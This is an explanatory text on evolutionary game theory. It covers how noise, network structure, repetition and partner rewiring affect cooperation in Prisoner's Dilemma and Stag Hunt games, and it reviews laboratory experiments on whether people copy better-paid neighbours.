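With moderate noise, cooperators and defectors can coexist over a range of payoffs. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), Szabó and Tőke showed that the share of cooperators falls continuously from 100% to zero as the temptation to defect rises. Defectors die out below a lower threshold of temptation, and cooperators die out above an upper one.

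The lecture slides *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* illustrate this for S = 0, K = 0.4 and four contacts per player. At b = 0.95, scattered defectors wander and multiply among cooperators. At b = 1.01, cooperation and defection are about equally common, and at b = 1.035 only small colonies of cooperators remain. There is no abrupt change at T = 1, which lies inside the range where cooperators and defectors coexist.

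Near each threshold, the share of the rarer choice is roughly proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58, so halving the distance reduces the share by about a third. Physicists call this behaviour directed percolation and find it in many models of spreading and extinction, including simple epidemic models.

How noise affects the upper threshold depends on the network. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki compared three lattices on which every agent has four contacts. One was the kagome lattice, made of triangles that meet only at their corners, so each agent belongs to two triangles. In *Cooperation in noisy case*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki added two random networks, also with four contacts per agent. All these results are for S at or just below zero, with agents updating one at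 a time.

| Network | Highest b at which cooperators survive, as noise approaches zero | Effect of adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 1 | rises to a peak near K = 0.32, then falls |
| Random network without triangles | 1 | rises to a peak near K = 0.37, then falls |
| Lattice of separate four-agent groups | 1 | almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | 3/2 | falls steadily |
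| Random network of triangles that share corners | about 3/2 | falls steadily |

At very high noise, the threshold approaches 1 on all five networks. The lattice of separate groups has the most triangles of the three lattices, with clustering of 1/2 compared with 1/3 for kagome, but it behaves like the square lattice because its triangles overlap only within groups of four. Szabó and colleagues conclude that low noise favours cooperation when overlapping triangles extend across the whole network.

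*Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) finds that the lower threshold approaches 1 at both very low and very high noise on the two lattices for which it reports this threshold, square and kagome. With very little noise, the mixed range therefore shrinks to the point T = 1 on the square lattice, but extends from 1 to 3/2 on kagome.

### Why noise helps only on some networks

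Vukov and colleagues explain the value 3/2 by following one triangle of cooperators among defectors, with S = 0 and little noise. Each cooperator earns a total of 2 from the other two. Each cooperator also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who each earn b from that cooperator.

One of these defectors soon copies the cooperator. The new cooperator earns only 1 and may switch back. The original cooperator now earns 3, and the remaining defector earns 2b by exploiting both cooperators. If b is below 3/2, this defector is likely to copy the original cooperator before the new one switches back. All three players in the second triangle then cooperate, and cooperation can continue to spread from its corners. The spread stops where two growing branches meet, because a defector between them can exploit cooperators on both.

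A clearly negative S makes it harder for this process to start. Each member of the first triangle then earns 2 + 2S, so a neighbouring defector has reason to copy one only if T is below that amount. At S = -0.4 the limit is 1.2, which is exactly the value of T in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, so the payoffs tie. At T = 0.5 and T = 0.8, cooperation can spread from triangle to triangle.

Without triangles, a new cooperator usually has only one cooperating contact, the agent it copied, and earns 1. A defector next to it that has no other cooperating contact earns b. With almost no noise, this defector never copies the new cooperator if b is above 1, however small the difference. Moderate noise makes small differences nearly irrelevant while leaving large ones decisive. For b = 1.03, the Fermi rule gives these probabilities of copying:

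| Noise K | Defector earning 1.03 copies a cooperator earning 1 | Defector earning 1.03 copies a cooperator earning 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | practically 100% |
| 0.32 | 48% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 55% |

At K = 0.32, defectors copy new cooperators almost half the time despite the small payoff gap, and a successful cooperator's strategy still spreads reliably. At K = 10, even a large payoff advantage has little effect on who is copied. On the square lattice, noise removes an obstacle to cooperation. That obstacle hardly exists on the kagome lattice, where noise mainly breaks up triangles that would otherwise be stable.

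Lattices with eight contacts also have overlapping triangles, and Szabó and colleagues found that noise affects them much as it affects the kagome lattice. *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* compares random pairwise copying at K = 0.03 with imitate-the-best on such a lattice. Pairwise copying gave fewer cooperators, and they died out at a lower b. At higher noise, above about K = 0.4, cooperators survived to higher b on the random network without triangles than on any of the other networks with four contacts, because that network has few closed loops where growing branches could block each other.

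### Noise inside the Stag Hunt

Most of these results are for S = 0. In the Stag Hunt, however, *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* shows an abrupt change from full cooperation to full defection at K = 0.25 with four contacts, with no mixed range between them. At lower noise, the same payoffs can lead to either uniform state, depending on the starting conditions and chance.

The direction of a border can influence which choice wins. In a coordination game on the square lattice at K = 0.3, the slides show one choice advancing along horizontal and vertical borders while the other advances along diagonal ones. An island of either choice has borders in all directions and eventually shrinks. The choice that forms a connected area across the lattice early on surrounds the other's islands and wins. Comparing the two choices at a single straight border would not reveal this.

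### When some copying ignores payoffs

Under the Fermi rule, payoffs influence even mistaken choices. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that sometimes ignore payoffs. With probability q, an agent copies a random contact, whatever either of them earned. Otherwise it imitates the best. The simulations used 3,000 agents on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks, with R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.4 and P between 0 and 0.5.

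These networks usually froze under imitate-the-best alone. Adding some blind copying led to full cooperation or full defection for most payoffs and values of q. For example, at T = 0.8 or T = 1.2, the five-agent network freezes under imitate-the-best with agents 1 to 4 cooperating and agent 5 defecting. Agent 5's only contact is agent 4, so blind copying soon makes agent 5 cooperate, and the network then stays in full cooperation.

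Unlike random switching, blind copying can change an agent's strategy only if at least one neighbour plays the other strategy. Full cooperation and full defection therefore both remain absorbing.

A lasting mixture survived only where P was low and agents often copied blindly. On random networks with P = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the time to reach a uniform state grew exponentially with population size. At the rate Vilone and colleagues estimate, adding 1,000 agents makes this time roughly 25 times as long. Rescaled to P = 0, this game has T = 1.42 and S = -0.05, so it is close to the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. At P = 0.3, which rescales to T = 1.57 and S = -0.43, the population always became uniform.

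Populations that settled on a single strategy did not always settle on cooperation. At P = 0.05, a little blind copying slightly increased cooperation, but more of it eventually reduced cooperation. When Vilone and colleagues replaced imitate-the-best with proportional imitation, the lasting mixture of strategies disappeared for all the payoffs they tested, and at most 15% of runs ended in full cooperation. When agents copied contacts in proportion to the contacts' payoffs, ignoring their own, full defection was only slightly more likely than full cooperation.

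### How many contacts an agent consults

Imitate-the-best and proportional imitation differ in how many contacts an agent consults and in whether chance plays a part. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies only the number consulted. In its model, a randomly chosen agent consults some of its contacts and copies one of them, with a slight preference for those that earn more. It ignores its own payoff. If it consults all its contacts, the rule is death-birth updating, which is standard in biology.

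They count cooperation as favoured if a given initial share of cooperators is more likely to take over than the same share of defectors would be. For games between two agents on a network where everyone has k contacts, with k above 2, their condition becomes

T < S + (k + 1) / (k - 1).

In two-player games, the condition for cooperation does not depend on how many contacts an agent consults, as long as it consults at least two. If it consults only one, payoffs cannot affect whom it copies, because it has no one else to choose. In games played in larger groups, the number does matter, and cooperation does better when agents consult members of different groups.

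With S = -0.4, the limit on T is 1.27 for four contacts and 0.89 for eight. Cooperation is therefore favoured at T = 0.5 and T = 0.8 in both cases, but at T = 1.2 only with four contacts. As the number of contacts grows, the limit approaches 1 + S, the risk-dominance line.

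## How contact structure can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

With S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, any two agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet the last condition in the previous section favours cooperation at these payoffs if every agent has four contacts. Agents with few contacts mostly meet agents who make the same choice, which changes each choice's average payoff. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) showed in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that this has the same effect as changing two of the payoffs.

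### Complete mixing with different payoffs

They derive this result for several updating rules. Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies in each step, and its contacts compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a social reading of the same rule, in which a random agent decides to revise and adopts the choice of one of its contacts. Either way, each contact's chance of success is proportional to its fitness,

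fitness = 1 - w + w × payoff,

where w sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. The revising agent's own payoff plays no part.

Ohtsuki and Nowak assume that w is close to zero, a case known as weak selection. On a large network where everyone has k contacts, with k above 2, the expected share of cooperators then follows the replicator equation for complete mixing, but with S + m in place of S and T - m in place of T. For death-birth updating with R = 1 and P = 0, the correction is

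m = (k + 1 + S - T) / ((k + 1)(k - 2)).

With these payoffs, the gap between cooperators and defectors becomes

f_C - f_D = S + m + x(1 - S - T).

The network therefore adds the same amount, m, to the gap at every share of cooperators, x. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, the gap under complete mixing runs from -0.4 when cooperators are rare to -0.2 when nearly everyone cooperates. If m is above 0.4, cooperation does better than defection at every share. If m is between 0.2 and 0.4, cooperation does better only when it is common enough, as in a Stag Hunt.

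| Contacts | m | S + m | T - m | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Harmony |
| 4 | 0.34 | -0.06 | 0.86 | Stag Hunt |
| 5 | 0.24 | -0.16 | 0.96 | Stag Hunt |
| 6 | 0.19 | -0.21 | 1.01 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads is (S + m) / (S + T - 1), which is x_e with the corrected payoffs. For the three values of T used throughout, it is:

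| Contacts | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | any share | any share | any share |
| 4 | any share | 3% | 30% |
| 5 | 13% | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 20% | 32% | cannot spread |
| 8 | 28% | 43% | cannot spread |
| Everyone | 44% | 67% | cannot spread |

At S = -0.4, contact structure moves the boundary between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma from T = 1 to T = 1.33 with four contacts and to T = 1.14 with eight. The boundary returns to T = 1 as the number of contacts grows. With four contacts, there is no qualitative change at T = 1.

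These percentages give only the direction of the average change. Under weak selection, chance largely decides which choice takes over a finite population. Researchers therefore compare a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N agents with 1/N, which would be its chance if payoffs had no influence. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for exceeding 1/N in large populations, which amounts to a threshold below one third. At T = 1.2, a lone cooperator's chance is therefore slightly above 1/N with four contacts and below it with five.

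Pi and colleagues also derive the condition, discussed in the previous section, under which a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. This condition is equivalent to a threshold below one half, so cooperation must be risk-dominant in the corrected game.

### Where the extra payoff comes from

Clusters form even when payoffs have no influence, because an agent that copies a contact ends up with the same choice. Under weak selection, these clusters arise from chance copying, and the game then has a small effect on which choice becomes more common. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* stresses that the game does not shape the clusters in this case.

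Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate how strongly cooperators cluster. On average, the share of contacts who cooperate is ((k - 2)x + 1)/(k - 1) for a cooperator and (k - 2)x/(k - 1) for a defector. If each individual has four contacts (k = 4) and 30% of the population cooperates (x = 0.3), these shares are 53% and 20%.

Now suppose that an agent revises its choice, and that one of its contacts cooperates and another defects. Each of these two rivals plays with the revising agent and with three others. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, their average totals are:

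| The revising agent had been | Cooperating rival | Defecting rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Defecting | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The cooperating rival is ahead by 0.12 around a cooperator and behind by 0.08 around a defector. When 30% of players cooperate, such pairs of rivals occur 1.5 times as often around defectors as around cooperators, so the two effects cancel exactly. Above this threshold, a larger share of the pairs is around cooperators, and cooperation increases.

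### Stag Hunt or Snowdrift first

Because the correction raises S and lowers T by the same amount, S + T does not change. On the payoff plane, the game moves along a diagonal, towards higher S and lower T. The sum S + T determines which region a Prisoner's Dilemma enters first:

- If S + T is below 1, T falls below 1 while S is still negative, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.
- If S + T is above 1, S rises above 0 while T is still above 1, and the game becomes Snowdrift.
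- If S + T is exactly 1, the game passes through the corner where all four squares meet and becomes Harmony at once.

In the running example, S + T is 0.8, so the game can become a Stag Hunt but never Snowdrift. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, S + T is above 1, so a small positive correction turns the game into Snowdrift and a larger one turns it into Harmony. Studying only the weak Prisoner's Dilemma would not reveal the change into a Stag Hunt.

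Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example of each kind with three contacts per agent. The first has T = 8, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Rescaling to R = 1 and P = 0 gives T = 1.75 and S = -0.25, which add up to 1.5. The correction of 0.5 turns the game into Snowdrift, where cooperators and defectors coexist in equal numbers. The second has T = 16, R = 15, P = 8 and S = 0. After rescaling, T and S add up to 0, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt in which cooperation spreads if cooperators make up more than 5/7 of the agents.

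### Benefit, cost and the number of contacts

Biologists often use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Rescaled, it has T = b/(b - c) and S = -c/(b - c), which always add up to 1. The outcome is therefore the same at every share of cooperators. Putting R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0 into the correction gives

f_C - f_D = k(b - kc) / ((k + 1)(k - 2)),

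which is positive when

b/c > k.

In the same year, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived this rule from a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They explain it with a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Each has k - 1 other contacts, and the clustering shares above imply that the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating contact than the defector. That contact gives the cooperator an extra b, but it loses c on each of its k contacts, so it is ahead if b is greater than kc.

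With T = 1.2, a game of this kind has S = -0.2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation is therefore favoured when agents have up to five contacts, neither strategy is favoured at six, and defection is favoured above six. If S is -0.4 instead and T is still 1.2, the outcome with four or five contacts depends on how many agents already cooperate.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with w = 0.01 on networks of 100 and 500 agents, with 2 to 10 contacts each and a million runs for each estimate. They found that b/c must exceed k, but this may not be enough on small networks. The rule matched the simulations better with 500 agents than with 100. It also worked fairly well on random and scale-free networks, with the average number of contacts in place of k, but less well when that average was 10.

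### Why pairwise comparison does not help

Under pairwise comparison, a random agent picks one contact and compares their payoffs using the Fermi rule. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that with weak selection the correction is then

m = (1 + S - T) / (k - 2).

The term m is negative in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the network makes cooperation less successful. For example, with four contacts, S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, m is -0.3, so the corrected game has S = -0.7 and T = 1.5.

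The rivals are now the two agents being compared, who are each other's contacts. Among their other contacts, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has its rival as a cooperating contact. On average, both therefore have the same number of cooperating contacts, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma the defector earns more. Under death-birth updating, the rivals are both contacts of the revising agent but usually not of each other, so the cooperator keeps its advantage of one extra cooperating contact.

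In a Stag Hunt, the correction for pairwise comparison is positive when T is below 1 + S and negative when T is above it, so it makes the risk-dominant choice easier to reach. With S = -0.4 and four contacts, the correction lowers the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread from 44% to 39% at T = 0.5, and raises it from 67% to 83% at T = 0.8. In earlier simulations of proportional imitation on random networks, the boundary was also at T = 1 + S, although payoffs influenced copying much more strongly.

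The correction also explains why a network can reduce cooperation in Snowdrift. It is negative in the part of that square where T is above 1 + S. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that this agrees, at least in direction, with Hauert and Doebeli's simulations. But under death-birth updating, they find that a network always helps cooperators in Snowdrift.

Under a third rule, intermediate between the other two, the revising agent either keeps its own choice or copies a contact's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Its own payoff therefore counts as one among k + 1, and the condition for cooperation becomes b/c > k + 2. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, the corrected T is exactly 1 with three contacts and above 1 with more, so giving the agent's own payoff the same weight as each contact's is enough to prevent the conversion into a Stag Hunt.

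### What the equation leaves out

The equation for networks is an approximation. Its derivation assumes that payoffs have only a slight influence, that all agents have the same number of contacts, k, and that the population is much larger than k. It also uses pair approximation, which tracks the choices of linked pairs but ignores further influence from contacts two steps away. This method suits networks without loops, and large random networks nearly meet this condition because short loops are rare in them.

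The lattice with eight contacts violates the condition on loops, and imitate-the-best violates the condition on weak influence. With eight contacts, S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, the equation predicts a Prisoner's Dilemma, but under imitate-the-best cooperators advance along straight borders on that lattice.

Later work dropped the assumption that all agents have the same degree. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* extends the equation to networks whose communities differ in how many contacts each member has. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that on large networks with unequal degrees, the required b/c is close to the average degree if everyone revises equally often, and lower if the agent with more contacts in each linked pair revises less often.

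### An exact condition for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) replaced the approximation with an exact condition for weak selection that holds for any network, including those with unequal degrees or links of different strengths. The paper uses death-birth updating with payoffs averaged over contacts.

Their method traces choices back in time. An agent copied its choice from some contact, which had copied it from another, and so on, so the history of a choice is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two agents meet after a short time, the two probably make the same choice. Let t_n be the average time until two such walks meet when they start at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps. Cooperation is favoured when

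b/c > t_2 / (t_3 - t_1),

provided that t_3 is greater than t_1. The comparison is between a cooperator and an agent two steps away, its rival for the place between them. The cooperator's benefits come from agents one step away, and its rival's from agents up to three steps away. Solving a set of linear equations gives the three times for any particular network.

If B is the required b/c, the condition for other games is

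T < S + (B + 1)/(B - 1).

With S = -0.4, this gives the following limits on T for some networks that Allen and colleagues analyse, when the number of outer agents is large:

| Network | Required b/c | Limit on T at S = -0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One hub with followers (a star) | infinite | 0.60 |
| Star whose followers are also linked in pairs | 8 | 0.89 |
| Two stars joined through a follower of each | 3 | 1.60 |
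| Two stars joined at their hubs | 5/2 | 1.93 |

A single link between two hubs thus changes the outcome at T = 0.8 and T = 1.2. In a single star, agents one and three steps from a cooperator are equally likely to share its choice, so clustering gives no advantage and the limit is the risk-dominance line. In the earlier two-hub example, the advantage of joined hubs came from high total earnings. Here it does not, because Allen and colleagues average payoffs.

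They also calculated the required b/c for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Cooperation was possible in 71% of them if b/c was high enough, and the required b/c always exceeded the average degree. It could vary widely among networks with the same average degree. Even small networks with identical lists of degrees sometimes required different values.

Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each agent in a large population has six contacts, with one link w times as strong as each of the other five. The required b/c is (w + 5)²/(w² + 5), which is 6 when all links are equal and about 3.9 when w is 4. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, cooperation is favoured when the required b/c is below 4.33, so making one of the six links four times as strong is enough. As w grows further, the requirement approaches 1, because the two agents in each pair then interact with and copy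 almost only each other.

In simulations with 100 agents, the condition remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5%. For stronger selection, no general formula or efficient method exists unless P = NP, which would make a large class of apparently hard computing problems easy. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) simplifies the condition for networks where every agent's links have the same total strength. A single number, the effective degree, then captures the whole effect of the network.

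### Playing the same contact again

A Prisoner's Dilemma can also become a Stag Hunt without any change in who meets whom, if agents respond to each contact's past choices. Suppose that after each round, the same two agents play again with probability d. Some agents always defect. The others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other agent's previous choice.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 1/(1 - d) each on average. When one meets a defector, it earns S in the first round and 0 afterwards, while the defector earns T once and then 0. Multiplying all these totals by 1 - d restores R = 1 and P = 0 and gives a new two-choice game with

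S' = (1 - d)S and T' = (1 - d)T.

It is a Stag Hunt when T' is below 1, which requires

d > (T - 1)/T.

At T = 1.2, d must be above 1/6. Repetition never turns the game into Harmony or Snowdrift, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always loses by cooperating first, which keeps S' negative however likely another round is.

Skyrms uses this argument in *The Stag Hunt* to interpret Thomas Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who sees no reason to keep agreements when breaking them pays. Hobbes answers that others will not deal with someone who breaks agreements. Skyrms's conditional cooperators never cooperate again after a defection, but they earn the same as tit-for-tat players against their own kind and against permanent defectors. His game has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, with a 0.6 chance of another round.

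| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator earns | 7.5 | 4 |
| Permanent defector earns | 7 | 5 |

After rescaling, this is exactly the Stag Hunt with S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, in which defection is risk-dominant. Skyrms concludes that repetition changes the problem of cooperation into the problem of trust in a Stag Hunt, rather than solving it.

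The earlier results for Stag Hunts then apply if agents play all their rounds with each contact before they revise. On a large ring under proportional imitation, cooperation spreads when T' is below 1 + S'. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, this requires d above 0.375. When d is between 1/6 and 0.375, the game is a Stag Hunt, but the ring still ends in full defection.

Repetition and limited contacts can also reinforce each other. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* applies the death-birth correction to the payoffs of repeated games. In the running example, T = 1.2 with six contacts remains a Prisoner's Dilemma without repetition. With repetition at d = 0.6, S' is -0.16 and T' is 0.48. The correction of 0.23 then makes S positive, which gives Harmony.

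The argument covers only two strategies, tit-for-tat and permanent defection. If a third strategy, always cooperating, is added to a population of tit-for-tat players, it earns just as much as tit-for-tat, so it can become common by chance. Permanent defectors could then exploit the agents that always cooperate.

### Leaving unhelpful contacts

Agents can also change whom they meet. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak study links that form and break much faster than agents revise their choices. If links between cooperators last longer than links between a cooperator and a defector, cooperators spend more of their time with one another.

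Each payoff then counts in proportion to the share of time that the link exists. Call this share A for two cooperators and B for a cooperator and a defector. Two defectors earn nothing, so it does not matter how often they meet. Dividing the payoffs by A gives a new game with

S' = (B/A)S and T' = (B/A)T.

This is the same change that repetition makes, with 1 - B/A in place of the chance of another round. A Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt when B/A is below 1/T. Snowdrift instead becomes Harmony, because its S is positive.

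In the paper's example, a link between two cooperators exists 62% of the time and a link between a cooperator and a defector 17% of the time. At S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, these shares give S' = -0.11 and T' = 0.33, and cooperation spreads once about 14% of agents cooperate. Agents in this model revise their strategies by pairwise comparison, so fast partner change helps cooperation under a rule for which a fixed network does not.

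Pacheco and colleagues tested a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 2 and S = -1, which needs a little over a third of agents to cooperate. When half of 100 agents cooperated at first, cooperation almost always took over if links changed quickly, but had no chance on a fixed complete network. The formula held over a much wider range of speeds than its derivation assumes. The outcome shifted from one to the other within a tenfold range of the ratio between the speeds.

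Skyrms describes a related model that he developed with Robin Pemantle, in which a small group of stag and hare hunters learn whom to visit from the payoffs of earlier visits. Over time, hunters of each type end up meeting their own type. If partners change quickly and hunters occasionally imitate the most successful member of the group, everyone eventually hunts stag. If hunters instead use best response, the group splits permanently into two classes that never meet, because each hunter's choice is already the best one against its current partners.

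*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) models agents that can cooperate partially, at a level between 0 and 1. The strength of the link between two agents is always the average of their levels. Agents gradually move their levels towards those of their contacts, and move faster towards those of contacts that earn more.

Suppose some agents start at level 1 and the rest at 0. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the share starting at 1 is between c/(b - c) and 1 - c/(b - c). The lower limit ensures that the cooperators earn more at the start. Later, when everyone's level is nearly the same, b must exceed 3c for an agent that cooperates slightly more than the others to gain more from stronger links than it loses by cooperating more. For the game with T = 1.2 and S = -0.2, where b = 6c,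 an initial share of 20% is enough.

Without noise, all agents converge on one level. If half start at 1 and payoffs have no influence, that level is 0.61 rather than 0.5, because everyone has stronger links to cooperative agents and so moves towards them more. When both conditions hold with some margin, the final level approaches 1 as payoffs gain influence. Small random changes in agents' levels can raise cooperation further on the changing network, because they let agents discover levels that nobody had tried. On a fixed complete network, the same changes lead towards defection.

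### Simulations of both games with rewiring

In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008) simulated partner change without assuming that it is fast. They used 1,000 agents on random networks with an average of 5, 10 or 20 contacts, and half the agents cooperated at first. On its turn, an agent considers dropping a link with probability q. Otherwise, it compares its payoff with that of a random contact and copies that contact's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference.

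Each agent gives each of its links a strength, which starts at 0.5, rises when the other agent cooperates and falls when it defects. Agents with weak links are more likely to try to drop a link, usually a weak one, but the other agent may refuse. They first look for a replacement among their contacts' contacts, which creates triangles.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survived in a small but clear part of the payoff range. It was more common when agents rewired often and less common when they had many contacts. Each run ended with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The population could therefore settle into either state, as in a Stag Hunt, though each encounter still had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

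Pestelacci and colleagues fixed S = 0 and varied P, so their games need rescaling for comparison. With an average of ten contacts and q = 0.8, three of their Prisoner's Dilemmas gave these results:

| Rescaled T | Rescaled S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | -0.11 | cooperation common |
| 1.89 | -0.11 | cooperation on average, but harder to reach |
| 1.17 | -0.67 | defection |

A low S was again a greater obstacle than a high T. The running example, with T = 1.2 and S = -0.4, lies between the first and third games, so these results do not show how it would end.

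Rewiring helped over a much larger part of the Stag Hunt range. In a game that rescales to T = 0.5 and S = -0.5, the threshold under complete mixing is exactly one half. About half the runs ended in full cooperation at q = 0.2, as expected from that threshold with an even start, and practically all did at q = 0.8.

Once everyone cooperated, agents had strong links and rarely changed them. Once everyone defected, their choices had reached an absorbing state, but the network never settled because agents kept replacing their contacts with other defectors.

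## Whether people copy better-paid neighbours: laboratory evidence

Most of the results so far assume that agents compare earnings and copy a contact that earned more. In laboratory experiments, people replace the agents. Each round, they make one choice that applies to all their contacts, see what those contacts did, and receive money according to their payoffs. Nobody tells them how to choose, so researchers can use their choices to test whether they copy better-paid contacts.

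Researchers usually compare a fixed network with a control in which people have the same number of contacts but meet new ones each round. Clusters of cooperators cannot last in the control. If clusters help cooperation, there should be more of it on the fixed network.

### Cooperation on lattices and on a network with hubs

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) recreated Nowak and May's model with 169 students in Madrid. Each student had a place on a 13 × 13 lattice and eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.43. After each round, the students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

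In the first 47 rounds, with fixed contacts, cooperation began above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds. Cooperation stayed around 20% during 60 control rounds. The students then played 58 more rounds with new fixed contacts, where cooperation started at 32% and soon fell back to about the control level. The researchers also simulated imitate-the-best on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Depending on the start, either nobody or nearly everybody ended up cooperating, and no run ended near the students' level.

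The same students played all three phases in order, so experience may have lowered cooperation in the control. Arne Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2010 experiment by using separate groups. They divided 400 people into groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with four contacts per person, and had them play for 25 rounds. Fifteen groups kept their contacts and ten did not. The benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, which rescales to T = 1.5 and S = -0.5. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and found that cooperation declined in both kinds of group, with no significant difference between them. Participants defected about three quarters of the time. However, groups of 16 leave little room for clusters, because one person and their four contacts make up almost a third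 of the group.

The largest of these experiments tested the prediction that hubs promote cooperation. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice with four contacts each, and another 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 contacts. The payoffs had the same proportions as in Madrid. On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. People with many contacts did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

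The screens showed each contact's payoff per link, not the total, which weakens this result as evidence against the hub models. In simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues where agents compared payoffs per link, cooperators almost disappeared from networks with hubs when T was above 1.2. Even if the participants had copied the contact with the highest payoff shown, hubs would have had little advantage at T = 1.43.

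### What participants responded to

Copying is hard to detect in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the best-paid neighbour is usually a defector, so anyone who defects, for whatever reason, appears to be copying. In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of choices matched the best-paid choice in the neighbourhood. To find out how many matches would arise by chance, Grujić and colleagues kept each student's sequence of choices but moved the students to random places on the lattice. Matches were about as frequent as before. In a questionnaire after the experiment, no student reported imitating the best-paid neighbour.

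The same test on Traulsen's data gave a slightly different result. About 75% of choices matched, which Grujić and colleagues found to be more than chance would produce, by a small but statistically significant margin.

Participants' own last choice and the number of contacts who had cooperated were better predictors of what they did next. The Madrid researchers called this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the second phase with fixed contacts, students who had just cooperated had a more than 50% chance of cooperating again if at least three of their eight contacts had cooperated. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and became slightly less likely to as more of their contacts cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found much the same behaviour on the lattice and on the network with hubs. The largest payoff difference that participants could see did not predict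 their next choice.

Reciprocity would explain why people reward cooperative contacts, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the Madrid control, where contacts changed every round, students who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again as more of their contacts cooperated. In Traulsen's groups, people reacted similarly whether or not their contacts changed. Even when contacts changed, though, a given contact had about a 27% chance of returning in the next round, because each group had only 16 people.

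Not everyone reacted to their contacts. In the second Madrid phase, 69 of the 169 students always or mostly defected, 9 always or mostly cooperated, and 91 were conditional cooperators. These differences may explain part of the apparent effect of mood. People who cooperated in the last round include more habitual cooperators than those who defected, so they would be more likely to cooperate in the next round even if nobody's mood changed. The pattern also appeared among the conditional cooperators alone, but they too may have differed in how readily they cooperated.

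### Showing people what their neighbours earn

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings from some players. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. All saw their four neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' total earnings. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which rescale to T = 1.25 and S = -0.25.

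Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to about 30% within ten rounds, whether earnings were hidden or visible. In the fitted model, participants who earn the same as their neighbours have about a 29% chance of switching in both conditions. With a payoff gap of 10 points, the chance is about 35% when earnings are hidden and 44% when they are visible. People therefore reacted more strongly to large gaps when they could see them, as they would if they copied better-paid neighbours.

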